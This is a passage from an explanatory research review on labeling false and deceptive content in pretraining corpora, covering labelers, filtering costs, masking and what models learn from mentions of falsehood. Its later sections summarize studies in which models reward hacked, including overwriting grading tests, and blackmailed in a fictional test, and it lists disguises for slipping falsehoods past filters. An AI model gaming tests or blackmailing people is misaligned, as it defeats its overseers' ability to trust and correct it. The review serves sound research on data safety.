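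The models' written reasoning supports that explanation. In 43% of a sample, the model tried to check whether the claim was true without being asked. Accuracy on false claims was 25.1% when the model did this and 75.8% when it didn't. To test whether the checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction to the prompt. Forbidding fact-checking raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Requiring it lowered accuracy to 37.2%. The models could evidently track the belief, but fact-checking interfered.

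Nguyen and Salim also tried intervening inside the models, by weakening each model's attention to the claim while it produced an answer. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71% and barely reduced its ability to check the same claims when asked. The other models gained little or nothing. Rewording the prompt is easier and more effective, at least for now.

A deception labeler has to judge both whether a claim is true and who is committed to it. Given "Petitioners contend that vaccines cause autism", a model distracted by the false claim may flag the ruling as false, even though the judge has only described what the petitioners contend. Nguyen and Salim's results suggest first asking who is committed to the claim, in a separate prompt that tells the model to ignore whether the claim is true, and then checking its truth. They tested single sentences and no closed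 frontier models, so a developer would need to confirm that this also works on whole documents.

The same confusion can spoil research that relies on labelers. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) found an apparent rise of 0.265 in the hallucination rate of AI agents that shared their outputs. When the judges counted only the values that agents asserted as their own, the change was −0.0208, which was indistinguishable from zero.

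### How much difference does "someone said" make?

In an October 2026 experiment on attribution, *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a short description of a scene and asked how likely some statement about it was. For example, a model might read that the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, then estimate the probability that it has rained. Jhang then added new information, such as news of a water-splashing festival nearby, and asked again. One version introduced the information with "Here is something else you learned", and the other with "Someone said that".

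When the prompt stated the information directly, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol shifted its estimate by an average of 25.3 percentage points in the expected direction. When the prompt only reported that somebody had said it, the shift was 5.4 points smaller, a reduction of about a fifth. Claude Sonnet 5.5's average shift fell from about 22 points to 19. Jhang tested 15 combinations of model and settings and found a reliable reduction in 13 of them, ranging from 2.0 to 8.9 points.

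The reported wording also made gpt-6.1-sol move the wrong way more often, 11.7% of the time instead of 9.2%. Two smaller models that Jhang ran locally showed the same tendency. So besides giving hearsay a bit less weight, the models sometimes seem to have inferred something else from a person's choice to make the statement, much as people might suspect a problem when a colleague volunteers that the accounts are in order.

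Jhang's results show that the word "said" makes a fairly small difference to what current models infer by default. They don't show that these models can't tell a report from a statement, because a model could be swayed by a remark and still label perfectly who made it. There is also no correct amount by which to discount a reported claim, and if a stranger mentions a festival down the road, there probably is one. Anyone who wants a labeler to treat "said" as decisive should put that in its instructions and then test whether it follows them.

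### Would several labelers do better than one?

Taking a vote among several labelers reduces errors when the labelers make different mistakes. In Wang and Song's test, however, all four models got the same text wrong 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent, and a vote would not have corrected those shared errors. The shared errors clustered on abuse aimed at individuals, which the models tended to count as hate speech and HateCheck does not.

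If several models tend to flag polite explanations of mRNA vaccines, taking a vote among them won't correct the error either. A developer would do better to find where definitions differ and settle them in the instructions. For falsehoods, that means deciding in advance how to label insinuations, uncommented quotations and other borderline documents, since otherwise each model will apply its own rule.

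People also disagree about what an author intended. The five researchers who labeled texts for Zhang and colleagues could answer "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain". Pairs of them agreed on the author's intention 71% of the time on average, compared with 83% on whether a text contained usable instructions for doing harm. Zhang and colleagues had picked many difficult texts, so people would probably agree more often on an ordinary sample. But an author's attitude still seems harder to judge than a text's content, even for readers who have a written definition and plenty of time.

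Gligorić and colleagues did not measure how accurately people would label their misinformation pairs when shown one text at a time, without knowing which were the replies, so there is no human error rate to compare with GPT-4's 10.21%. A tired human reader might also mislabel some of the refutations that GPT-4 got wrong.

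## How could a web-scale pipeline label these documents?

The full prompt that worked best for GPT-4 made it reason step by step about every text. That takes a lot of computation per page, and *Olmo 3* still had 9.7 billion pages after removing junk and duplicates from its original 252.6 billion. A realistic pipeline would run a small labeler on every page and use a large one only on pages where its judgment matters.

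### Small labelers that imitate large ones

Developers already sort web pages by topic this way. For *Organize the Web* (2025), a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) labeled 80,000 pages by topic and format. The researchers trained a classifier with 140 million parameters, first on a million labels from a smaller Llama and then on the larger model's labels. The *Olmo 3* team replaced that classifier with a simpler one to save time. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model labeled 104.6 million pages to train a labeler with half a billion parameters. Training the small labeler on 82 billion tokens instead of 12 billion did not improve its agreement scores, so developers probably don't need labels on that scale.

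A fast classifier can easily learn to label a page's topic from its vocabulary, but an author's commitment to a claim can depend on one verb or on a sentence several paragraphs away. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) describes a classifier that sees only the first 512 tokens of a page. Its accuracy was 2.1% lower than a slower labeler's on timeliness, which usually shows in the opening paragraphs, but 17.4% lower on document type. Such a classifier could easily mistake a fact-check for an endorsement if the page opens with a senator's claim and doesn't reach "this is false" until the sixth paragraph. A labeler of false claims should start at the claim, wherever it occurs, and read some way in both directions.

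### MythTriage

*MYTHTRIAGE* (Jung, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing design for labeling false claims. It measures how often YouTube videos promote eight myths about opioid addiction, such as that medication for addiction merely replaces one drug with another, and that the herbal drug kratom is a safe alternative to opioids. For each myth, a labeler reads a video's title, description, tags and transcript and marks the video as supporting the myth, opposing it or neither. A news report that takes no side counts as "neither", as does a video about something else. The label therefore comes close to recording the video-maker's commitment to one particular claim.

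Six clinical researchers labeled 310 videos for all eight myths. Their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Jung and colleagues then tested ten language models against the experts' labels using macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three labels so that the very common "neither" doesn't dominate the result. GPT-4o did best, scoring between 0.82 and 0.87 depending on the myth. The researchers used it to label the remaining 1,466 videos in the search results, then trained a copy of DeBERTa, a small model, on those labels for each myth. The small models scored between 0.60 and 0.78.

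MythTriage combines the two. DeBERTa labels every video, but the pipeline sends a video to GPT-4o if DeBERTa's confidence is below a threshold or if the label it assigned was often wrong during validation. On the experts' videos, the combination scored between 0.68 and 0.86. It matched GPT-4o on the myth that treatment should aim at complete abstinence from opioids, but had to send 67% of the videos to GPT-4o to do so.

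When Jung and colleagues ran the system on 164,085 videos that YouTube recommended, GPT-4o had to supply a much smaller share of the labels, 5.4% of 1.3 million. This was presumably because most of the videos had nothing to do with the myths. The table gives the researchers' estimates of time and cost.

| Labeler | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One expert, paid the US federal minimum wage | 8,209 | $59,500 |
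| GPT-4o alone | 1,240 | $21,800 |
| MythTriage | 300 | $1,282 |

Clinical experts charge more than $7.25 an hour, so the saving over human labelers would be larger in practice. GPT-4o accounted for $1,175 of MythTriage's $1,282, so the cost depends almost entirely on how often the small model passes a case to it.

Overall, nearly 20% of the YouTube search results supported myths and 30% opposed them, so about 40% of the videos that took a side were supportive. For kratom, supporting videos outnumbered opposing ones, 36% to 22%. YouTube's search engine chose these videos, so the figures don't carry over to a web corpus.

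The accuracy figures may not carry over either. The researchers had picked the experts' videos to include plenty that supported or opposed a myth. When they checked 100 randomly chosen recommendations instead, the scores ranged from 0.77 to 1, but the kratom sample had one video that supported the myth and 99 that neither supported nor opposed it. We learn very little from such a test about how a labeler performs when endorsements are rare, as they are on the web.

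### From 164,000 videos to billions of pages

At the same prices, running MythTriage's small model on all 9.7 billion pages for a single myth would cost about $57,000. If it passed 5.4% of the pages to GPT-4o at 1.7 cents each, that would add $8.7 million. *Olmo 3* puts the computing cost of training its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million. Random web pages would probably need GPT-4o less often than videos about drugs, and newer models may be cheaper, but checking for thousands of myths would soon use up any saving.

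Reading only the relevant pages would cost much less. Jia and colleagues' estimates imply that about 148,000 documents in Dolma take a side on whether vaccines cause autism. GPT-4o could read all of them for about $2,500, though including the neutral reports would add to that. Finding the relevant pages would cost more than reading them.

Keyword search takes the least compute, but it misses a lot. For example, Jung and colleagues illustrate support for the replacement myth by quoting a speaker who says that time on Suboxone, a medicine for opioid addiction, doesn't count as "clean time". Nobody would think to put that phrase on a keyword list. A small classifier trained on labeled pages might learn to spot such passages. Many false positives would be acceptable, because a larger model would check everything the classifier flagged.

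*Deep Ignorance* describes a working filter of roughly this kind. A blocklist flags documents with at least two hazardous terms, and a mid-sized classifier selects which of them to remove. Removing every flagged document instead left the models with the least hazardous knowledge but lowered their average score on general knowledge by just under one percentage point. Filtering with the classifier still reduced hazardous knowledge substantially, and general knowledge rose slightly when the researchers also applied both steps to the final stage of training. The classifier should matter more for false claims, because most of the pages that a keyword search finds may be refutations.

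Labeling pages after the training mix is selected would also cost less, because only 3.15 billion of the *Olmo 3* team's 9.7 billion web pages made it into the final mix. The team repeated its highest-rated pages up to seven times, so a labeling mistake on one of them would be repeated too. That is a good reason to send those pages to the better labeler.

### How many corrections would a filter delete?

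Jia and colleagues estimate that Dolma contains about 46,000 endorsements of the link between vaccines and autism and about 102,400 refutations. The table shows how three filters would label them. The rates for the two GPT-4 filters come from Gligorić and colleagues. With the plain question, GPT-4 caught 91.98% of misinformation and wrongly flagged 10.21% of refutations. With the full prompt, it caught 89.57% and wrongly flagged 4.18%.

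| Filter | Endorsements removed | Refutations removed | Refutations lost per 100 endorsements removed | Support ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 31% |
| Keywords | 46,000 | 102,000 | about 220 | nothing left |
| GPT-4, plain question | 42,300 | 10,500 | about 25 | 3.9% |
| GPT-4, full prompt | 41,200 | 4,300 | about 10 | 4.7% |

The keyword filter leaves the model with no documents on the subject, whether they support the false claim or correct it. Both GPT-4 filters lower the support ratio to roughly the level it already has for microchips in vaccines, and they differ mainly in the corrections they delete.

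For the microchip claim, the same calculation is a reason not to filter at all. The full prompt would remove about 296 of Dolma's 330 endorsements and 331 of its 7,900 refutations, so the developer would delete more refutations than endorsements to improve a ratio of endorsements to refutations that was already low. It would make sense to estimate the balance for each claim before filtering it.

These calculations are illustrative, since the error rates come from short posts. They leave out documents that take no side, which the keyword filter would also delete, and they treat errors as random. GPT-4 tended to flag polite explanations of how vaccines work, so the 4,300 lost refutations might include a large share of the most informative ones.

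### Should labels cover documents or passages?

A filter that removes whole pages loses a page with every false positive. The average web page in the *Olmo 3* team's pool has about 840 tokens, and the sentence that causes the false positive may have ten. Labeling spans (stretches of text shorter than a document) would limit the loss to those ten tokens. Developers already edit spans for other reasons. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes removing personal details from pretraining text.

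Rathi and Radford provide the best evidence that finer labels help. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models without harming related knowledge of biology, and compared filtering whole documents with filtering individual tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less harm to knowledge of biology, and the gap grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on unfiltered text could match the token-filtered model's medical ability with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, and the document-filtered model's with about 1/30.

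They also tested the effect of wrong labels by randomly flipping some of their best classifier's labels. The first few errors did the most harm, and later ones mattered less. The classifier itself disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. Aggressive filtering can make up for a poor classifier here because the web has so much biology that a large enough model can relearn the subject from whatever remains. But Dolma has only about 170 refutations of the claim that magnets treat arthritis, so an aggressive filter could leave a model with almost none.

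Two of their findings are more encouraging for anyone who wants to label false claims:

- Token classifiers could learn from coarse labels. When Claude Sonnet 4 labeled whole sentences or documents instead of tokens, the resulting classifiers were only slightly worse. People who label falsehoods could therefore mark sentences and not worry about exact boundaries.
- A large token classifier trained on a much smaller one's labels became more accurate than the small one. A large document classifier trained in the same way did not.

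One caveat is that medicine is a topic, and words like "catheter" belong to it in almost any sentence. The words "vaccines cause autism" are the same in a campaigner's blog and in a fact-check, so a token classifier would have to infer from the surrounding text who is asserting them. Rathi and Radford found that a classifier needs to see the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" can belong to biology or computing. But the sign that a claim is being quoted may be a heading much earlier in the document. Rathi and Radford hypothesise that their results would extend to filtering text that encourages misaligned behaviour.

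### What should a label record?

The earlier commitment tables can become a practical label whose four main entries are the claim, the source, the author's commitment and the labeler's confidence. Suppose a parenting blog contains this passage: "My neighbour told me that vaccines cause autism. I laughed at her. Then she sent me the research, and she was right." Its label might read as follows.

| Entry | Value |
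|---|---|
| Claim | Vaccines cause autism (number 212 on the list of false claims) |
| Source | The neighbour, committed to its truth |
| Author's commitment | Committed to its truth |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Location | Second paragraph, sentences 1 to 3 |

A labeler that stopped at "told me" would get the author's commitment wrong, so the location has to cover all three sentences. Commitment takes the same three values as before, plus "unclear" for passages that are themselves ambiguous, such as insinuation. Low confidence describes the labeler, and is a reason to send the passage to a better labeler.

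The verdict on whether a claim is true is better kept in the list of claims, with its date and evidence, than in the label. If a verdict changes, the developer can correct one entry instead of relabeling billions of pages. The labeler can also focus on who is committed to the claim without having to check facts at the same time, which caused many of the errors in the tests of false beliefs.

Labeling each claim separately also avoids some difficult judgments. Jung and colleagues found 63 videos in their search results that supported one myth and opposed another. When two of the researchers tried to give each video an overall label, their agreement on the first 32 was only 0.347. After long discussions, their agreement on the rest was 0.688. They decided, for instance, that a video counts as supporting myths if it debunks a minor one and promotes a more harmful one. A labeler that judges each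 claim separately doesn't need a rule like that, though a developer may need one when deciding what to do with a page.

The *Olmo 3* filter for personal data suggests that a scheme with several questions can run on a large collection. It used two small language models, with 12 billion and 4 billion parameters, that read only the opening of each document, which kept the compute low enough to process about 156 million PDFs.

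The scheme's main weakness is that it depends on a list. An employee's email telling a customer that a plant is down for repairs won't match any entry, and neither will a new rumour or a lie about somebody's neighbour. A pipeline built this way would label well-known misinformation but miss most of the private deception that a developer might also want to find.

### Removing, tagging, masking and rewriting

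The developer still has to decide what to do with a flagged passage. The options differ most when the label is wrong, as the table shows for a fact-check that a labeler has mistaken for an endorsement.

| Treatment | Campaigner's blog, correctly flagged | Fact-check, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the page | The model never sees the blog | The model never sees the correction |
| Tag the page | The model learns from the blog, with a warning attached | The model learns from the correction, with a warning attached |
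| Mask the false sentence | The model still learns from the rest of the blog | The model still learns from the correction |
| Rewrite the page as a correction | The blog becomes a refutation | The fact-check stays a refutation, in other words |

Masking can leave the marked words visible as context or replace them with a blank. If the marked words are the senator's claim in a fact-check, leaving them visible trains the model to write "They do not" after the claim, but not to write the claim itself. With a blank, the model would learn to write "They do not" without seeing the claim. The blank worked better in Rathi and Radford's tests on medical knowledge. For false claims, keeping the context seems more sensible, but this would need testing.

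Masking suits a long, mostly sound page with one bad paragraph. It suits the campaigner's blog less well, because masking "Vaccines cause autism" leaves in place "and the doctors know it" and everything else he builds on the claim.

Tagging fact-checks by mistake could make a model worse at correcting myths. Maini and colleagues inserted their warning marker at random positions in harmful text, amounting to 5% of its length. When the trained model writes, a search procedure can drop any continuation after which the marker becomes likely. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses the same method. If fact-checks carried the marker, the model might avoid answers that repeat a myth in order to correct it. A marker scattered through a page also doesn't show which sentence is false. Placing it around the passage, with a note such as "false claim, made by the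 author", would be more informative.

Rewriting tolerates mistakes best of the four, and it costs little once a labeler has found the pages. The full prompt would flag about 45,500 pages on vaccines and autism. If they were of average length, GPT-4o could rewrite them for about $500 at 2025 prices, plus the cost of the instructions. The rewriting model would need good instructions, though. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* turned the most harmful examples into conversations in which somebody makes a request and gets a refusal. A refusal would be a poor response to a parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism, because the parent needs an answer.

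A reasonable policy would treat pages according to their labels. A developer could remove or rewrite pages labeled with high confidence as mainly endorsing the claim, mask isolated endorsements in other pages, and leave uncertain cases alone or send them to a better labeler. Pages whose authors reject the claim or take no position on it would stay as they are.

### Falsehoods disguised as reports

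Leniency towards reports and rebuttals gives a dishonest writer somewhere to hide, as Gligorić and colleagues warned. Three disguises would be easy to produce:

- A site prints a 2,000-word "letter from a reader" arguing that vaccines cause autism, and adds no comment. The reader may not exist.
- An article attributes the claim to "many experts", none of whom it names.
- A page follows the layout of a fact-check without denying anything: "Myth: vaccines cause autism. Fact: officials have never ruled it out."

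The labeler should catch the last one if it looks for a denial instead of words like "myth". The other two are harder to catch, because real newspapers also print readers' letters and quote unnamed experts.

The earlier figures for vaccines and autism show roughly how much disguise a lenient rule can tolerate. The full prompt keeps about 6,200 more refutations than the plain question but misses 1,100 more endorsements. If campaigners disguised another 5,100 endorsements so that the full prompt missed them and the plain question still caught them, the two would make the same number of mistakes. That is about one in eight of the endorsements the full prompt would otherwise catch. The break-even number would be lower for a developer who thinks a missed endorsement does more harm than a lost refutation.

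Most pages already on the web are probably not disguised in this way, at least not to get past a pretraining filter, because they were written for readers and sometimes for platform moderators. This could change once developers announce that they filter for falsehood, since a government or company that wants to influence future models would then have a reason to study the filter's rules. A stricter filter that deleted every report of a false claim wouldn't solve the problem, because the same people could get genuine reporting deleted by making sure it quoted their false claims.

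Looking at whole websites would help. One letter printed without comment is weak evidence about an editor, but a site with 300 letters that all blame vaccines, none followed by a reply, is plainly promoting the claim. A labeler can mark each letter's author as committed and the editor as uncommitted, and the developer can then count the letters on each site. The developer could also mask long unchallenged quotations as a further precaution, since an honest newspaper would lose very little.

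Before relying on the pipeline, a developer could take a few thousand documents known to endorse a falsehood and have a language model rewrite each one as a news report, a reader's letter and a fake fact-check. The share the labeler missed would show how easily people could evade it. The test should include the same number of genuine reports, letters and fact-checks, because otherwise a labeler that flagged everything would pass.

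## What do models learn from text that describes falsehood or deception without endorsing it?

A perfect labeler would flag the campaigner's blog and pass the other five vaccine documents, but a developer would still have to decide how to use all six. The labels only record what each author claims is true, and a document's effect on a model depends on what the model learns from its words during training.

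Pretraining makes a false claim quoted in a fact-check more probable, just as it does any other text in the training data. If a fact-check quotes a senator saying that vaccines cause autism and then denies it, the model would ideally learn only that the senator said this and the fact-checker denied it. But the model uses the same weights to produce all its text, so an update that makes the claim more probable after "the senator said" could also make it more probable where nobody is quoting a senator. Experiments are needed to measure how much this happens.

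### Belief and imitation

A document that only mentions a falsehood could do harm in two ways. A model trained on it might believe the claim, which here means only that the model treats the claim as true when it answers questions or carries out tasks. The model might also imitate the conduct the document describes.

A model could learn a false belief or a habit of deceiving from the earlier email in which an employee tells a colleague, "Tell them the plant is down for repairs." It could conclude that the plant was down, or it could start inventing repairs whenever a customer complained. The fact-check about vaccines mostly risks teaching a false belief, while a detailed account of how a fraudster satisfied the auditors mostly risks teaching a model to imitate the fraud. Every sentence in that account may be true, so a labeler that looks for false claims might find nothing to flag.

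Statistics about existing corpora can't separate these effects. For example, the weak correlation between a medical claim's support ratio and models' false answers comes from corpora that mix endorsements with refutations, so it doesn't show what the refutations do on their own. To measure that, researchers have to choose what a model trains on and then test it.

### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

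People discount claims from a source that has often been wrong. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether training can produce something similar in a language model (*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, 2024). They gave 4,000 famous people meaningless aliases, then fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters (trained it further on a small, specialised set of text) in two stages.

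The first stage included statements such as "Define xyz Cleopatra", meaning that xyz is another name for Cleopatra, along with questions and answers about xyz. The researchers replaced the word "define" with one of two random strings, which served as tags. Statements with the reliable tag always matched the answers, so if xyz was Cleopatra, the answers gave xyz's occupation as queen. Statements with the unreliable tag never matched, so one might identify abc as Socrates while the answers described someone who had lived in the United Kingdom.

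In the second stage, the model saw statements about new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions or answers. When it was then quizzed on these aliases, it answered more accurately if the statement had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently, so it had in effect already learned how much to learn from each source. The difference was small but held up across 20 runs, and it grew when the tags were better predictors in the first stage.

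The strings had no meaning beforehand, so the model must have picked up their significance from how well each one predicted other text. A model in pretraining might likewise learn to take less from text that follows the word "myth", or from a website whose claims rarely fit anything else. But two further results complicate this:

- On a more direct test, which asked for the name of the person behind an alias, statements with a brand-new tag worked better than statements with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why.
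- In a side experiment with "is" and "is not" as the tags, the model took more from the "is" statements when asked directly who an alias was. On questions about the person's attributes, such as nationality, the "is" statements had no advantage. Perhaps denials leak into indirect answers, or perhaps the model had learned too little from either kind of statement to answer those questions.

This design can show that ordinary training can make a model more receptive to one source than another, but not that models do this with real websites, because the data were artificial, as the researchers acknowledge. Being more receptive to reliable sources also wouldn't solve the problem of mentions, because even a careful newspaper quotes false claims every day. A model that learned everything in the newspaper as fact would learn those claims too.

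Reliability in this experiment also meant agreement with the rest of the training text, which isn't the same as truth. Krasheninnikov and colleagues worry that widespread conspiracy theories could look reliable to a model because so many documents support them.

### Do warnings stop a model from believing a false claim?

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model believe false claims, then checked whether warnings would prevent this. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and academic papers, that treated it as true. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is about 350°F). They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. For most claims, the model then relied on the falsehood in related tasks and defended it in debates.

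The researchers next put disclaimers at the top of every document. One said that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer one also listed the false parts, and another called the document a fake from "Makebelievistan". These disclaimers weakened belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible claims.

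When the researchers asked the models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models pointed to the disclaimers and recognised the contents as false. So a model may understand a warning when asked about it and still learn from the text as if the warning weren't there. A labeler built on that model could classify every fact-check correctly, but a developer could infer very little from this about what the model would learn from training on fact-checks.

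The experiment also suggests that tagging may not work. If a developer keeps the campaigner's blog and adds the tag "this page is false" at the top, the model may still learn the blog's claims as true.

The experiment's documents were too unlike fact-checks to show that fact-checks teach the myths they debunk. Below the disclaimer, each document stated the false claim as fact for roughly 500 tokens, with supporting details, and none argued for the truth. A fact-check spends most of its length explaining what is wrong. Slocum and colleagues found that documents instilled belief best when they reinforced the claim directly and fitted a consistent story in which it was true, and a decent fact-check does neither. Belief also took a very large number of documents to appear, typically 2,000 to 10,000 about a single claim, and in the main experiments such documents made up half of the training set.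 The experiment compares assertions with and without a warning label, and shows that the label alone often doesn't prevent belief.

Slocum and colleagues also rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none at all, and belief in the false claims hardly changed. This seems to conflict with the experiment on tags. A likely reason for the difference is that the tags predicted the answers perfectly, whereas a professor's name in ordinary web text is a much weaker guide to whether the next sentence is true.

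### Training on falsehoods with corrections attached

A debunking text warns that a claim is false and also supplies the correct information. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such material for "model immunization", in which developers would fine-tune models on small amounts of false claims, each marked as false and paired with a correction.

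They collected 1,611 claims about politics, health and science that fact-checkers had rejected, and mixed them with 30,609 ordinary questions and answers, so the false claims made up 5% of the examples. After training, four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters rejected an average of 76.0% of 200 false claims that they hadn't trained on, up from 45.8%. The models' average accuracy on Lin and colleagues' benchmark of popular misconceptions rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. Their scores on a test of general knowledge barely changed.

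The training also helped with subjects it hadn't covered. After training on health claims alone, a model rejected 84.2% of new false claims about health, 68.5% of those about science and 61.8% of those about politics. Increasing the share had diminishing returns. Going from 5% to 20% raised one model's rejection rate from 79.0% to 85.0%, but its general knowledge score ended up 3.2 points lower than where it had started.

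These results suggest that training a model on more than a thousand false claims, with corrections, can make it less likely to endorse false claims in general. They don't show that the labels or corrections caused the change, because Raza and colleagues didn't compare these models with others trained on the same claims without labels, or on only the ordinary questions. They also don't report testing whether the models had started rejecting true claims, although a model that rejected everything would score 100% on their measure. They acknowledge that heavy doses of the false claims might make a model refuse to discuss vaccines at all.

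Neither Raza and colleagues nor Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared models trained on text that asserts a false claim with models trained on text that only mentions it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, made a related comparison using real posts. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over fire-related matters, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained separate copies of a model on the misleading posts, corrected versions of the posts, and neutral text. They asked each copy for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson.

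Arson arrests came up in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the misleading posts, compared with 3 of 36 from models trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 from models trained on neutral text. Correcting the posts therefore removed most of the effect, and the difference between 3 and 1 is too small to interpret. But a writer can correct a post either by repeating the false statement and refuting it or by replacing it with the true one, and only the first tests what models learn from a falsehood that is mentioned but not endorsed. The result is stronger evidence about the effect of training on accurate text than about the effect of training on debunkings.

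The bushfire study also found that when the researchers kept the misleading wording about arrests but gave the true figure of 24, models still generated the claim that police had arrested people for arson. This matters for anyone who plans to label or mask short passages, because a labeler that checked only the number would have passed those posts.

Tian and Rizoiu also found that direct questions are an unreliable test of what a model has learned. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. The researchers then asked each model a series of yes-or-no questions about which group of cities contained the capital, and used a fixed rule to turn the answers into a choice of city. False training raised the share of false choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. False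 training could also change these choices without changing the model's direct answer. In a test with a smaller dose of false training, one model still preferred the true capital for 15 of 33 items when asked directly, but those items accounted for 26 of the 63 cases in which its choice from the yes-or-no questions switched from the true capital to the false one. A model that correctly denies that vaccines cause autism could therefore still be influenced by the claim when, say, drafting a vaccination schedule for a clinic.

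### Reading about cheating

To study imitation, researchers have to give a model the chance to misbehave. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment on reward hacking, a form of cheating in which a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a model asked to write a program might overwrite the tests used to grade the program.

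Hu and colleagues generated two large sets of documents, one describing Claude, Anthropic's assistant, as a model that always reward hacks when it can, and the other describing it as a model that never does. The documents discussed reward hacking in general terms without demonstrating it. The researchers trained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks with an incentive to cheat, such as writing a favourable phone review from a list of specifications. They also checked the written reasoning for signs that the models were trying to maximise reward. The table gives the results for XL, the largest model in a series of different sizes, and for Haiku, a separate model.

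| Model and measure | Before | After documents in which Claude always reward hacks | After documents in which Claude never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| XL, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The two sets used words related to reward hacking about equally often, but reward hacking rose after training on the documents about a cheating Claude and fell after training on those about an honest Claude. Merely reading about cheating would have increased it in both cases, so the models were responding to what the documents claimed about Claude. Two smaller models were exceptions. The documents about a cheating Claude didn't increase reward hacking in model L, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. The documents about an honest Claude didn't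 reduce it in model S, which often failed to stay on task anyway.

Documents that described Claude as never reward hacking still made XL reason about reward more often. Hu and colleagues think this happened because some of the documents included the argument that following the user's wishes is the best way to maximise reward. Models can apparently pick up a way of thinking that a document mentions in passing, even when the document discourages the behaviour itself.

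Realistic later training removed the worst effects. With only minimal training in how to format answers, the Haiku model trained on documents about Claude cheating tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of programming tasks, compared with 0.02% for a model not trained on those documents. Once the researchers trained the models to be helpful and harmless, attempts fell to zero or nearly zero. The increase in deceptive behaviour also disappeared, apart from a small rise in deceptive reasoning under one training method. Slight increases in milder reward hacking remained, though some may be noise.

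In a separate experiment, later training made the models appear well behaved, and the researchers then rewarded them for hacking. Models that had been trained on text about Claude cheating adopted reward-seeking reasoning much more readily than the others. So later training can hide an effect without removing it completely.

Hu and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the amount of exposure was far from natural. The models were trained on 149.9 million tokens of documents about a cheating Claude, in three passes at the end of pretraining.

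The more important caveat for a deception labeler is that the documents, while only describing cheating, made a claim about Claude in their own voice, and a model might well apply a description of Claude to itself. A news report about a human liar makes no claim about how an AI assistant behaves. The experiment can therefore show that descriptions of an AI system's character influence a model's conduct, but not that a court record of a fraud trial would make a model more dishonest.

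Stories can influence conduct in the same way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) reduced a model's rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about well-behaved AI systems. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning. The stories were openly fictional, so a text evidently doesn't have to assert anything to change how a model behaves. But like the text that shifted models' conduct in *Alignment Pretraining*, they were about AI systems. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Kutasov and colleagues compared training on an asserted false claim with training on a mention of the same claim, which wasn't the purpose of either study.

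### When the description includes an example

Some documents describe deception by reproducing it. For example, a security guide might reprint an entire scam email under the heading "Don't fall for this". The guide is meant to warn readers, but training on the page still teaches a model to predict every word of the scam.

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested a similar case with insecure code. He fine-tuned a model with about 3 billion parameters on different kinds of text about insecure code, each mixed with clean code, and then asked it to write programs.

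| Training text | Programs with insecure code |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code marked "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% |
| Explanations of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references, as in fiction and news | 23.3% |

The warnings made little difference. All the percentages in the table are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 programs for each row. If so, the warnings changed the result from 25 insecure programs to 23, and the experiment couldn't reliably detect even a moderately large benefit. The effect of explanations without code is equally uncertain, since the difference between 10 programs out of 30 and 5 out of 30 could easily be chance. The gap between showing the code and only describing it is much larger and is unlikely to be chance.

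Enkhbayar concludes that models learn what tends to follow a context, not why it is there. He cites an internal feature that was active when a model wrote insecure code, whether or not a warning preceded it. This evidence is fairly weak because he measured the feature in a different model, and because one would expect a feature linked to code to respond to the same code in both cases.

The model trained on warnings also reproduced the warning every time, so it had learned the whole pattern, including the instruction not to use the code. This might be harmless or even useful for a fact-check, because a model that repeats a myth and then corrects it has given a reasonable answer. It is less reassuring for a scam email, because anyone who wants to use the email can delete the warning.

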